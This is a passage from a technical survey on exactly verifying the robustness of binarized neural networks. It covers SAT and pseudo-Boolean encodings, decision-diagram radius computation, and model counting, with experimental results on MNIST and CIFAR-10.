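The sum can now become a count. Let s be the number of inputs that agree with their weights, meaning that xⱼ = aⱼ. Each agreement adds 1 to the sum and each disagreement subtracts 1, so the sum is s − (N − s) = 2s − N. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

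s ≥ D, where D = ⌈(N + t)/2⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Written as a 0/1 variable, an input with weight +1 agrees when it is true, and an input with weight −1 agrees when it is false. The neuron's output bit is thus a reified cardinality constraint: it is true exactly when at least D of N literals are true. The sequential counter turns this into clauses.

In the example, D = ⌈(2 − 1.267)/2⌉ = 1, so the neuron computes x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. Running the original three steps on all four inputs gives the same result:

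| x₁ | x₂ | y | z | Output | Agreements s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 | 1 |

Adding a third input of weight +1 and lowering b to −2 changes t to 0.233 and D to 2. The neuron is then a majority vote over x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃.

When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron outputs +1 when *at most* (N + t)/2 inputs agree, rounded down. Narodytska and colleagues do round down in this case, but their text keeps the "at least" form. With α = −0.12 in the two-input example, t is 2.067 and the neuron outputs +1 on all four inputs. The constraint as printed would give +1 on only one of them. An implementation with this error would soon report attacks that fail on the real network, so the error is probably only in the text. (If α is 0, the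 output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ.)

### Comparing two classes

Each class score in the last layer is again a sum of inputs with weights of −1 or +1, plus a real constant. Narodytska and colleagues encode the choice of the highest score by comparing the classes in pairs.

Take the original class c and a rival d, with constants b_c and b_d. Where both classes give an input the same weight, it adds the same amount to both scores and drops out of the comparison. On the remaining M inputs the two weights are opposite, so every agreement with d is a disagreement with c. Class d scores at least as high as c exactly when at least

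⌈(M + (b_c − b_d)/2)/2⌉

of these M inputs agree with d's weights. This is another reified cardinality constraint, and the rounding is safe for the same reason as before.

For example, suppose class 1 has weights +1 and −1 and the constant −0.5, and class 2 has weights −1 and +1 and the constant 0.2. Class 1 wins when at least ⌈(2 + 0.35)/2⌉ = 2 of the literals x₁ and ¬x₂ are true. Both are true only for the input (+1, −1), where the scores are 1.5 and −1.8.

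With ten classes, a robustness check needs only nine comparisons, one between the original class and each other class, rather than the 45 needed for a full ranking. It also needs a clause requiring at least one other class to beat the original.

### Circuits with shared counts

Cheng and colleagues took their method from hardware verification and treated the BNN as a circuit. Their neurons have no batch normalization, so the threshold is always half the number of inputs. Each neuron compares every input with its weight using an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when two bits are equal, then counts the 1s and checks whether they are a majority.

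A small extra circuit is connected to the network and outputs 1 exactly when the network violates the property being checked. Hardware engineers call the combined circuit a miter. They commonly use miters to compare two designs. Both designs receive the same inputs, and the miter outputs 1 if their results differ. In either case, the property holds if a SAT solver proves that the miter can never output 1.

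Such a circuit repeats a lot of work. With a constant weight, an XNOR gate can only return the input or its negation. Two gates per input are therefore enough for a whole layer, or 400 instead of 40,000 between two layers of 200 neurons. (Narodytska and colleagues need no such gates, because their clauses can use a negated input directly.)

Counting takes more steps, but neurons can share some of them. If r neurons have identical weights on the same m inputs, the number of those inputs that agree with their weights is the same for all r neurons. The circuit can count them once, which saves (r − 1)m counting steps. In the paper's small example, three neurons with six inputs each need 18 steps in total, and two shared counts save six. Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the best single group to share is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic, which let them share about 60% of the counting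 on average.

They tested these savings on ten networks with random weights, each with 400 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The solver ran 1.8 to 27 times faster on all ten, and its total time fell from almost three hours to 31 minutes.

They checked whether any input could score highly for two classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road", rather than whether the network was robust around a given image. On a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, the solver took 64 minutes to prove that no input reaches 95% of the maximum score for both classes. On the largest network, with 3,000 hidden neurons, it took about ten minutes to find inputs that reach 40% for both, but it hit the two-hour limit without an answer at 60% and at 95%.

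The result that took 64 minutes to prove may also have an easy proof. Each class score counts how many of the 500 neurons in the last hidden layer agree with that class's weights. If the weights of the two classes differ on m neurons, each of those neurons agrees with exactly one class, so the two scores add up to at most 1,000 − m. Both can reach 475 only if m is about 50 or less. The weights for two different road signs very likely differ on more neurons than that, and if so, this arithmetic settles the question without examining the rest of the network. Clause learning is bad at finding such counting arguments, as with the pigeonhole problem in Haken's proof.

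### Guided search

Narodytska and colleagues also tried to make the problem easier to solve by splitting the network in two after its first hidden layer. One formula, the generator, encodes the permitted changes to the image and the first layer. The other, the verifier, encodes the remaining layers and the requirement that the predicted class change. The two formulas share only the first layer's output bits, which numbered 200 in the experiments.

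The search repeats these steps:

1. The solver finds a solution to the generator, which gives a permitted change to the image and the resulting 200 bits. If there is no solution, the image is robust.
2. It fixes these bits in the verifier. This is quick, because with its inputs fixed the rest of the network just runs forwards. If the class changes, the search has found an attack.
3. Otherwise, the solver identifies a subset of the fixed bits that already rules out a new class. A new clause in the generator then forbids that combination.

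The third step saves the most work. If fixing three of the 200 bits is enough to keep the class unchanged, one clause excludes all 2¹⁹⁷ patterns that contain those three values. This technique, called counterexample-guided search, is common in hardware and software verification.

The four-bit classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) shows how the generator and verifier work together. Take the input 1111 and a limit of one flip. The generator contains the two AND gates, with outputs a and b, and the verifier contains the OR gate. Suppose the generator's first solution flips nothing, so a = b = 1. The verifier fails because a = 1 alone keeps the classifier's output at 1, so the generator gains the clause (¬a). Its next solution flips x₁, which gives a = 0 and b = 1. The verifier fails again because of b, and the generator gains (¬b). Both gates must now output 0, which takes two flips, so the generator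 has no solution left and 1111 is 1-robust. With a limit of two flips, the next solution could flip x₁ and x₃, and the verifier would accept it.

Cheng and colleagues describe a similar search in the opposite direction. It uses the back half of the network to find bits that would violate the property, then uses the front half to check whether any input can produce them. They publish no timings for it, so it isn't clear which direction works better.

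### Results on 600 images

Narodytska and colleagues trained BNNs on three versions of MNIST: the plain digits, digits rotated by random angles (MNIST-rot), and digits on a background cut from a black-and-white picture (MNIST-back-image). Each network had four hidden layers, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others. Accuracy was 95.7% on the plain digits, 71% on the rotated ones and 70% on those with backgrounds.

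The experiments used 200 correctly classified images from each dataset, 20 per digit. The grey value of each pixel could change by at most 1, 3 or 5 levels. The solver first searched for changes to only the half of the pixels with the most influence on the output, then searched over all pixels if that failed. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses.

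They compared plain SAT solving, guided search and integer programming, which solves linear inequalities over whole numbers. The integer program used the same rounded thresholds. The table shows how many of the 200 images each method settled within 300 seconds per image, either by finding an attack or by proving that none exists.

| Dataset | Bound (grey levels) | SAT | Integer programming | Guided search |
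|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| MNIST-rot | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| MNIST-rot | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| MNIST-rot | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| MNIST-back-image | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| MNIST-back-image | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
| MNIST-back-image | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

Both SAT-based methods beat integer programming in every row. Integer programming sometimes has a lower average time, such as 31.5 seconds against 77.3 for plain SAT on MNIST at bound 1, but that average covers only the 130 images it settled, which were probably the easier ones. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, attribute the advantage of SAT solvers to the yes-or-no form of the question, which gives an integer program nothing to maximise. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural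 Network Verification Problem* (2025) is a recent attempt to improve the integer programming approach.

Guided search, which splits the network, had a lower average time than plain SAT in eight of the nine rows, but it settled fewer of the plain digits.

A settled image is not necessarily robust. On the plain and rotated digits, the methods settled more images as the bound grew, most likely because a larger bound makes attacks easier to find. In her overview, Narodytska wrote that most of the tested images were not robust. The paper separately counts certified images, those with a proof that no attack exists, only for MNIST-back-image. The last two columns come from subtracting these counts from the totals above.

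| Bound | Certified by SAT | Certified by integer programming | Certified by guided search | Attacked by guided search | Not settled by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 96 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 3 | none | 4 | 112 | 84 |

The guided search shows that between 138 and 147 of the 200 images are robust at bound 1, between 21 and 102 at bound 3, and between 4 and 88 at bound 5. The number of certified images therefore falls sharply partly because fewer images are robust and partly because the solver runs out of time on more of them.

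### Grey levels and flipped bits

The bounds of 1, 3 and 5 in this experiment are L-infinity bounds on changes to the grey pixels, not limits on the number of flipped bits. The SAT method's totals of 138, 20 and 3 certified images are therefore not counts of 1-robust, 3-robust and 5-robust images. Przybysz and colleagues later used the same three numbers as limits on flips, so the two kinds of bound are easy to confuse.

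The network first turns each grey pixel into a bit by batch normalization and a sign function, which together give each pixel a cut-off. If the L-infinity bound lets a pixel cross its cut-off, its bit can flip, and otherwise its bit is constant. The bits that can flip may do so in any combination.

Suppose 60 pixels of an image lie within five grey levels of their cut-offs. A certificate that lets every pixel change by up to five grey levels covers all 2⁶⁰ combinations of flips among those 60 bits. It doesn't cover flipping a single pixel in the middle of a bright stroke, because that pixel is too far from its cut-off, though any Hamming bound of at least 1 would allow that flip.

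The cut-offs may also explain why an invisible change of one grey level can alter the class. Batch normalization tends to put a pixel's cut-off near its average value in the training images. Near the edge of a plain digit that average is close to 0, so raising a black pixel from 0 to 1 may be enough to flip its bit. A picture in the background raises these averages and spreads the values out, which fits the finding that MNIST-back-image images were the hardest to attack.

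Switching to a Hamming bound requires little change to the formula. The condition on each pixel's grey value,

|τᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where τᵢ is the change in pixel i, gives way to a single condition on the flip bits:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e₇₈₄ ≤ k

The clauses for the neurons and for comparing classes stay the same. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, write the question in this form, with the XOR of the original and altered bits in place of eᵢ. Narodytska and colleagues had already pointed out that their encoding allows any linear bound, including one on the total change over all pixels, which for black-and-white images is the number of flips. They tested only the L-infinity version.

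The size of the formula is a bigger problem. A counter for a first-layer neuron with 784 variable inputs and a threshold near 392 needs about 307,000 variables, so 200 such neurons need about 61 million. The formulas in the experiment averaged 1.4 million variables for the whole network, so most pixels must have been constants. Under a Hamming bound any pixel can flip, so none can be held constant to make the formula smaller.

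When k is small, the formula can also use fewer and smaller counters. Since k flips change a first-layer neuron's number of agreements by at most k, a neuron more than k agreements from its threshold cannot change its output. With k = 3, for instance, a neuron with 410 agreements and a threshold of 392 always outputs +1 and needs no counter. For a neuron closer to its threshold, the formula can start from the known number of agreements, subtract the flips at inputs that agreed and add the flips at inputs that did not. The counters for these flips only need to count up to k.

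## From yes or no to distances and counts, 2018 to 2021

The 2017 encodings show whether any permitted change alters the class, but not how many do. A solver returns "satisfiable" whether one input in the ball gets a different class or a million do. "Satisfiable" is also the usual result on small networks. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, ran a solver on 960 robustness questions about small BNNs, and 835 were satisfiable.

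From 2018 on, researchers developed two ways to get more than a yes-or-no answer. One converts the classifier into a decision diagram, which makes radii and counts easy to compute. The other, model counting, keeps the formula but counts its solutions instead of looking for one.

### The radius as a shortest path

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for evaluating a Boolean function. Each node tests one bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at a leaf that gives the class. All paths test the bits in the same order, and the diagram keeps only one copy of any part that would otherwise appear twice. For the four-bit classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄), four nodes are enough:

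| Node | Edge for 0 | Edge for 1 | Fewest flips to leaf 0, from 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (start) | x₃ | x₂ | 2 |
| x₂ | x₃ | leaf 1 | 2 |
| x₃ | leaf 0 | x₄ | 1 |
| x₄ | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | 1 |

Two edges lead to the x₃ node, because once the first pair has failed it no longer matters which of its bits was 0.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche showed in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) how to compute the radius from such a diagram. Take an input x. An edge that agrees with x costs nothing, and an edge that disagrees costs one flip. A path to the leaf of the other class then describes a way to change the class, and its cost is the number of flips. Bits that the path skips keep their original values. The radius is therefore the length of the shortest path from the start to the opposite leaf. For a node v that tests bit i,

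dist(v) = min { dist(child for xᵢ), 1 + dist(other child) },

where dist is 0 at the leaf of the other class and infinite at the leaf of the original class. Working upwards from the leaves takes one step per node. The last column of the table does this for 1111 and gives a radius of 2.

The hard part is building the diagram, whose size depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. With twenty pairs instead of two, testing each pair's bits one after the other takes 40 nodes. Testing the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits takes about 2.1 million, because the diagram then needs a separate node for each combination of values of the first bits.

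### From neurons to networks

A single neuron has a small diagram if its weights are integers. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1. Once A and B are known, only their sum matters. If the sum is 0, the output is 0; if it is 2, the output is 1; and if it is 1, the output depends on C. The diagram therefore has one node for A, two for B and one for C.

The diagram for a neuron with n inputs needs at most one node for each pair of position and running sum. Shi and colleagues use this to prove that the diagram has O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For a BNN neuron with 256 inputs and weights of −1 or +1, W is at most about 512, so the bound is on the order of 131,000 nodes.

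Real-valued weights are much worse because almost every combination of inputs can give a different sum. The best general bound Shi and colleagues cite is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, or 2¹²⁸ for 256 inputs. One can round the weights to a few digits and scale them to integers, but each extra digit multiplies W by ten. Shi and colleagues tried this on a single neuron that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Its accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory, though the extra digits would have done little for accuracy.

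To handle a whole network, Shi and colleagues combine the neurons' diagrams into a circuit. They convert the circuit, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the binary decision diagram. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s · t, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

### The average radius

A diagram of the whole classifier covers all 2ⁿ inputs, so it can also be used to compute their average radius. To do this, Shi and colleagues start with the set of all inputs of class 1 and remove every input that is one flip away from an input outside the set. The remaining inputs have a radius of at least 2. Repeating this step leaves those with a radius of at least 3, and so on until the set is empty. An input of radius r belongs to r of these sets, so the sizes of the sets add up to the sum of the radii.

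In the four-bit example, the sets for class 1 have 7, 1 and 0 members, and only 1111 remains after the first removal. The sets for class 0 have 9, 1 and 0 members, and the first removal leaves only 0000. The radii add up to 18, so the average over the 16 inputs is 1.125. With diagrams, the same procedure works on sets far too large to list.

Shi and colleagues applied it to two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 2s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Both networks had two small convolutional layers and one output neuron, and they differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

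| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average radius over all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest radius of any input | 27 | 13 |
| Average radius over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |

Accuracy alone would not have shown how much the networks differ. But averaging over all 2²⁵⁶ inputs exaggerates the difference, because nearly all of them look like random static that no one will ask the network to classify. Network 1's average radius is 3.3 times network 2's over all inputs, but 1.7 times on real digits.

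A large radius for an input far from real images may even be a fault. For a similar network that separates 0s from 1s, Shi and colleagues found an image of a 0 in which keeping three pixels white guarantees the output 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. They filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

### Estimating a count with random constraints

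Model counting does not require building the diagram. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues used it in a tool called NPAQ to estimate how many inputs in a Hamming ball change a BNN's predicted class. They proved that counting these inputs exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula, so NPAQ approximates the count.

The formula's extra variables can distort the count. Sinz's shorter sequential counter, for example, does not fix every running total, so the same set of flips can appear in several solutions. NPAQ uses a different encoding with a similar problem, so it counts only distinct settings of the input bits.

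The counter adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each constraint fixes whether the number of 1s among a random selection of about half the input bits is even or odd, which roughly halves the number of solutions. The counter keeps adding constraints until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list them all. If 50 solutions remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2¹², or 204,800. The counter repeats this with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

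Two parameters, ε and δ, control the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ true count × (1 + ε).

Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if 1,000 inputs change the class, the estimate will be between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. A smaller δ requires more repetitions, and a smaller ε requires listing more solutions each time. In three tests, reducing ε to 0.1 made counting take 16 times as long on average but changed the estimates by about 10% or less, so typical errors are probably well below the guaranteed limit.

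They tested four BNNs on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, using 30 test images for each network. The table gives the average percentage of altered images whose predicted class changed. The last three percentage columns cover only images with exactly the stated number of flips. NPAQ had 24 hours for each count.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Counts not finished |
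|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 of 120 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 of 120 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 of 120 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 of 120 |

Baluta and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate network also has the most class-changing inputs holds only at five flips, where NPAQ finished just 13 of the 30 images. At the other numbers of flips, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons has more.

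These balls are also small enough to search completely. A 100-bit image has about 75 million variants with exactly five flips, so at a million inputs per second an exact count takes 75 seconds. Random sampling would be faster still. If the true share is 22%, testing 10,000 random variants normally gives an estimate within one percentage point, which is much closer than a factor of 1.8. Baluta and colleagues reject sampling because it fails for rare events, and 10,000 samples would indeed almost certainly miss a class change that occurs in one variant in a billion. The random constraints work equally well for rare and common solutions, but this experiment barely tested that advantage because the average shares were above 10%.

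### Exact counts in a ball

Decision diagrams can count exactly how many inputs within a given number of flips change the class. Each node stores the number of ways to reach the opposite leaf with each number of flips, rather than only the smallest number of flips needed. If a path skips a bit, the count includes both values of that bit. In the four-bit example, the nine inputs of class 0 consist of 4 that are two flips from 1111, 4 that are three flips away and 1 that is four flips away. So 4 of the 11 inputs within two flips of 1111, or 36%, change the class.

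Building a diagram for all inputs is rarely possible for a BNN. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built one with 153 million nodes in three hours for a network with 36 inputs, but a network with 64 inputs exceeded their eight-hour limit. Their tool, also called BDD4BNN, normally covers only one Hamming ball. The ball's diagram is compact because each node only needs to record a position and the number of flips so far. Fewer than 5,000 nodes represent all 2.45 trillion images within five flips of an MNIST digit. The tool then works through the network layer by layer, keeping only the bit patterns that inputs in the ball can produce.

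Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on eight networks with ten images each. It finished all 80 cases at two, three and four flips, 75 at five and 48 at six. An earlier method, which built the diagram by repeatedly querying the network, had taken 403 seconds at six flips on a BNN with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds on a somewhat larger network.

The next table compares the tool's average times on two of the networks with the time to try every input at a million per second.

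| Flips | 100 inputs, layers of 100 and 50: BDD4BNN | Every input | 784 inputs, layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50: BDD4BNN | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 5 milliseconds | 5.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 63 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 24 minutes | 4 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 4 hours |
| 5 | 4.7 hours (6 of 10 images) | 79 seconds | 12 seconds | 28 days |
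| 6 | out of memory on all 10 | 21 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 years |

On the smaller images, a simple loop would give the same number faster than the diagram. On full-size digits, BDD4BNN proved something a loop could not, which is that for eight of the ten images, a network with 30 neurons in its first layer gives the correct class for every image within six flips. The width of the layers affects the running time more than the number of inputs does, because 30 neurons can pass on only a limited variety of patterns, however many pixels they read. With 50 neurons in the first layer, the average time at six flips rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours, and the computation did not finish for one of the ten images.

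Zhang and colleagues also compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 counts at two to four flips. BDD4BNN finished all of them and NPAQ finished 115. Averaged over the images for each network and radius, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster. At least 80% of NPAQ's estimates should be within the permitted factor of 1.8, but only 89 of the 115 (77%) were. This is weak evidence against NPAQ, because chance could easily explain a shortfall of three percentage points.

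The two tools may also have counted different things. BDD4BNN counted images whose class differed from the true digit, while NPAQ counts those whose class differs from the network's original answer. These counts can differ greatly when the network already misclassifies the original image, as it did in 14 of the 40 pairs of network and image. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, switched to NPAQ's definition and still found exact counting hundreds of times faster on average. They also built the diagrams in parallel on many processor cores.

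### Approximate counters in 2025

Approximate counting has improved since then. Yang and colleagues built a counter that handles each neuron as a single constraint instead of translating it into clauses. With 5,000 seconds per question, it finished 868 of the 960 robustness questions from NPAQ's experiments. The standard approximate counter finished 770, and an exact counter that works on clauses finished 424.

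Their tool can also produce a certificate listing the solutions found in each round. A separate program confirms these solutions, then has a SAT solver prove that no others exist and checks that proof. Yang and colleagues obtained fully checked results for 827 of the questions, compared with 41 for the earlier method, whose certificates had to list values for a huge number of extra variables. A certificate cannot rule out unlucky random constraints, so a checked estimate still has up to a 20% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8.

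The benchmark is now too easy to show how useful such counters are. In 600 of the 960 questions, the ball holds only 5,051 images. One core testing a million inputs per second would take less than three hours to try every input for all 960 questions, and the counts would be exact.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

When flips happen by chance, a proportion is useful only if it weights each input by how likely it is. Counting every input in the ball equally gives most of the weight to inputs with the largest number of flips. In the five-flip ball around an MNIST image, over 99% of the images have exactly five flips, but with memory faults, one flip is usually far more likely than five.

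Counts for each number of flips solve this problem. If c_j inputs at distance j change the class and each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance of a class change is the sum over j of

c_j · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

In the four-bit example, let cₖ be the number of inputs that differ from 1111 in exactly k bits and get a different class. Then c₂ = 4, c₃ = 4 and c₄ = 1. If each bit flips independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of a class change is about 0.04%, even though 4 of the 11 inputs within two flips of 1111 (36%) get a different class.

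A low proportion of misclassified images offers little protection against an attacker, who chooses which bits to flip. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks, with 100 inputs, misclassified at most 3% of the images within six flips of an image of a 0. The radius of that image was 3, so an attacker who knows which pixels to change needs only three flips. A SAT solver can find those three pixels without counting the misclassified images.

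## Faster solvers and networks trained to be checked, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, exact checks still scaled worse for BNNs than for ordinary networks, even though bits ought to be easier to reason about than real numbers. Integer programming could already handle ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Jia and Rinard wrote that year that BNN solvers were too slow to give any meaningful measure of robustness. Two groups responded by changing the networks as well as the solvers.

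### Sparse weights and stable neurons

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, looked for features of a BNN that slow down a SAT solver. One is density. If every weight must be −1 or +1, each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input, and the size of its sequential counter grows with the number of inputs times the threshold. They therefore also allowed weights of 0. Training keeps a real-valued version of each weight, and they set the weight to 0 when that value was within 0.03 or 0.04 of zero, depending on the dataset.

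Another obstacle is that a neuron's output is unknown. Suppose y is true exactly when at least two of a, b and c are true, and a is known to be false. If y had to be true, b and c would both have to be true. While y is undecided, b and c can take any values, so the solver can deduce nothing about them and has to guess. To reduce this guessing, Narodytska and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons, which give the same output for every permitted input and so can be replaced with constants in the formula. On average, about 40% of the neurons became stable.

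The network had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and 623,000 weights. On plain MNIST digits, allowing weights to be zero left 32,000 nonzero weights, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. Adding a penalty on large weights left 20,000, with 96.0% accuracy. The formulas for this last network averaged 8,000 variables and 20,000 clauses, while the 2017 formulas averaged 1.4 million variables for a smaller network. The dense version usually ran out of its 10 gigabytes of memory before the formula was built. For the sparse networks, the solver reached an answer for at least 95% of the images within 100 seconds in all but one setting.

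Stable neurons made solving three to six times faster, but they could also make a network easier to attack. In one test on plain digits, with a bound of five grey levels, the solver found attacks on 13 of 100 images without the stability term and on 43 with it.

### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard called their system EEV, for efficient exact verification. Its solver, MiniSatCS, extends the SAT solver MiniSat to represent a neuron as one reified cardinality constraint instead of translating it into clauses.

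A full sequential counter needs 6 variables and 17 clauses to encode a neuron that outputs y = 1 exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. MiniSatCS instead stores the three literals, the threshold and the output, and tracks how many of the literals are true and how many are false. It does all the propagation with four rules, which the table gives for a neuron that requires at least k of n literals to be true.

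| The solver knows | It concludes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k literals are true | y is true | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 give y = 1 |
| n − k + 1 literals are false | y is false | x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 give y = 0 |
| y is true and n − k literals are false | the other literals are true | y = 1 and x₁ = 0 give x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 |
| y is false and k − 1 literals are true | the other literals are false | y = 0 and x₁ = 1 give x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 |

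The top two rules carry information forwards, from a neuron's inputs to its output, and the bottom two carry it backwards, for instance from the requirement for a different class towards the image. If a conclusion contradicts a value already set, the solver learns an ordinary clause from the conflict.

The clauses of a sequential counter lead to the same conclusions, but through a chain of running totals. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold near the middle needs about 307,000 of these totals, while MiniSatCS updates two numbers. However, MiniSatCS has no variables for the running totals, so it cannot learn clauses about them. In the earlier four-bit example, the solver used such a clause to rule out two flips at once.

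### Cardinality networks and pseudo-Boolean solvers

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with several other ways of handling counts, including cardinality networks. A cardinality network uses small two-input circuits to sort n literals so that the true ones come first, and keeps only as many outputs as the threshold b requires. The b-th output is true exactly when at least b literals are true. This encoding needs on the order of n log² b variables and clauses, compared with nb for a sequential counter. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 58,000 instead of 307,000 for 784 inputs and a threshold of 392. With a threshold of 3, the two are about equal.

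A pseudo-Boolean solver works with linear inequalities over bits, so it needs no counter at all. Two inequalities describe a neuron that requires at least b of the literals l₁, …, lₙ:

l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ b·y

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ b − 1 + (n − b + 1)·y

When y = 1, only the first inequality has any effect, and it requires at least b true literals. When y = 0, only the second has any effect. A pseudo-Boolean solver can add inequalities together, which gives it short proofs of counting facts, such as the pigeonhole principle, that plain clause learning cannot prove efficiently. Jia and Rinard used RoundingSat, a leading pseudo-Boolean solver, and Z3, a general-purpose solver that turns counts into sorting circuits as needed.

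The table shows average solving times in seconds over 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. "Small" networks have two convolutional layers and "large" ones have four. All are BNNs trained with one or both of the methods described below, except the one marked "uneven", which includes zero-valued weights of the kind Narodytska and colleagues used.

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat with sequential counters |
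|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, large | 0.66 | 34 | 147 | 226 |
| CIFAR-10, small, uneven | 0.27 | 0.36 | 412 | 327 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 1.4 | 19 | 3,515 | 168 |

MiniSatCS was fastest on every network, by factors of 1.35 to about 5,000. The comparison with MiniSat is the most informative, because the two solvers share most of their code. RoundingSat usually came second and was almost as fast on one network, which suggests that much of the gain comes from not translating counts into clauses. The cardinality-network encoding was tested on only two MNIST classifiers. It was faster than sequential counters on one (0.034 seconds against 0.060) and slower on the other (0.388 against 0.242), probably because the thresholds in these classifiers were too low for its better growth rate to matter.

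### BinMask and lower thresholds

EEV includes more than a solver. Jia and Rinard noticed that setting small weights to 0 distributes the zeros poorly across layers. In their small MNIST network, 81% of all weights were 0, but only 16% of those in the first convolutional layer were. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so each remaining weight in that first layer appears in 196 neurons, while a weight in a fully connected layer appears in one.

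Their remedy, BinMask, gives every weight W a second trainable number M that decides whether the weight is present:

weight = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2

The weight is sign(W) if M is positive and 0 if M is negative. Training starts with every M positive and lowers them, so weights that contribute little become 0, regardless of their position. The share of zeros in the first layer rose from 16% to 91%. A filter in that layer has 16 weights, so a first-layer neuron depended on between one and two pixels on average instead of thirteen.

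The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002, while accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%. These averages overstate the typical gain, because 6 of the 40 images hit the one-hour limit on the old network and account for most of its average. The median fell from 4.3 seconds to 0.002, a factor of about 2,000. On the large MNIST network, BinMask alone made no difference, and the solver still ran out of time on about 70% of the images.

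There the thresholds were the problem. Any neuron can be written as "at most b of these literals are true", since negating the literals turns "at least" into "at most". Cardinality bound decay adds a penalty to the training objective for each neuron:

η · max(b − 5, 0)

Here η sets the strength of the penalty, and thresholds up to 5 are not penalized. A low b shrinks the sequential counter in solvers that use one. In MiniSatCS, b + 1 true literals are enough to determine the neuron's output, however many others are unknown. A low b also makes outputs more predictable. If 20 literals were coin tosses, at most 10 would be true 59% of the time, but at most 3 would be true only about 0.13% of the time.

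In a large MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the penalty cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, solving time fell from 206 seconds to 0.009, but accuracy dropped much further, from 53.9% to 35.2%. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since a neuron with a predictable output passes on less information. However, the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, trained without the penalty, withstood a gradient attack on 15.3% of images, compared with 24.7% for the network trained with it.

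### Better gradients for training

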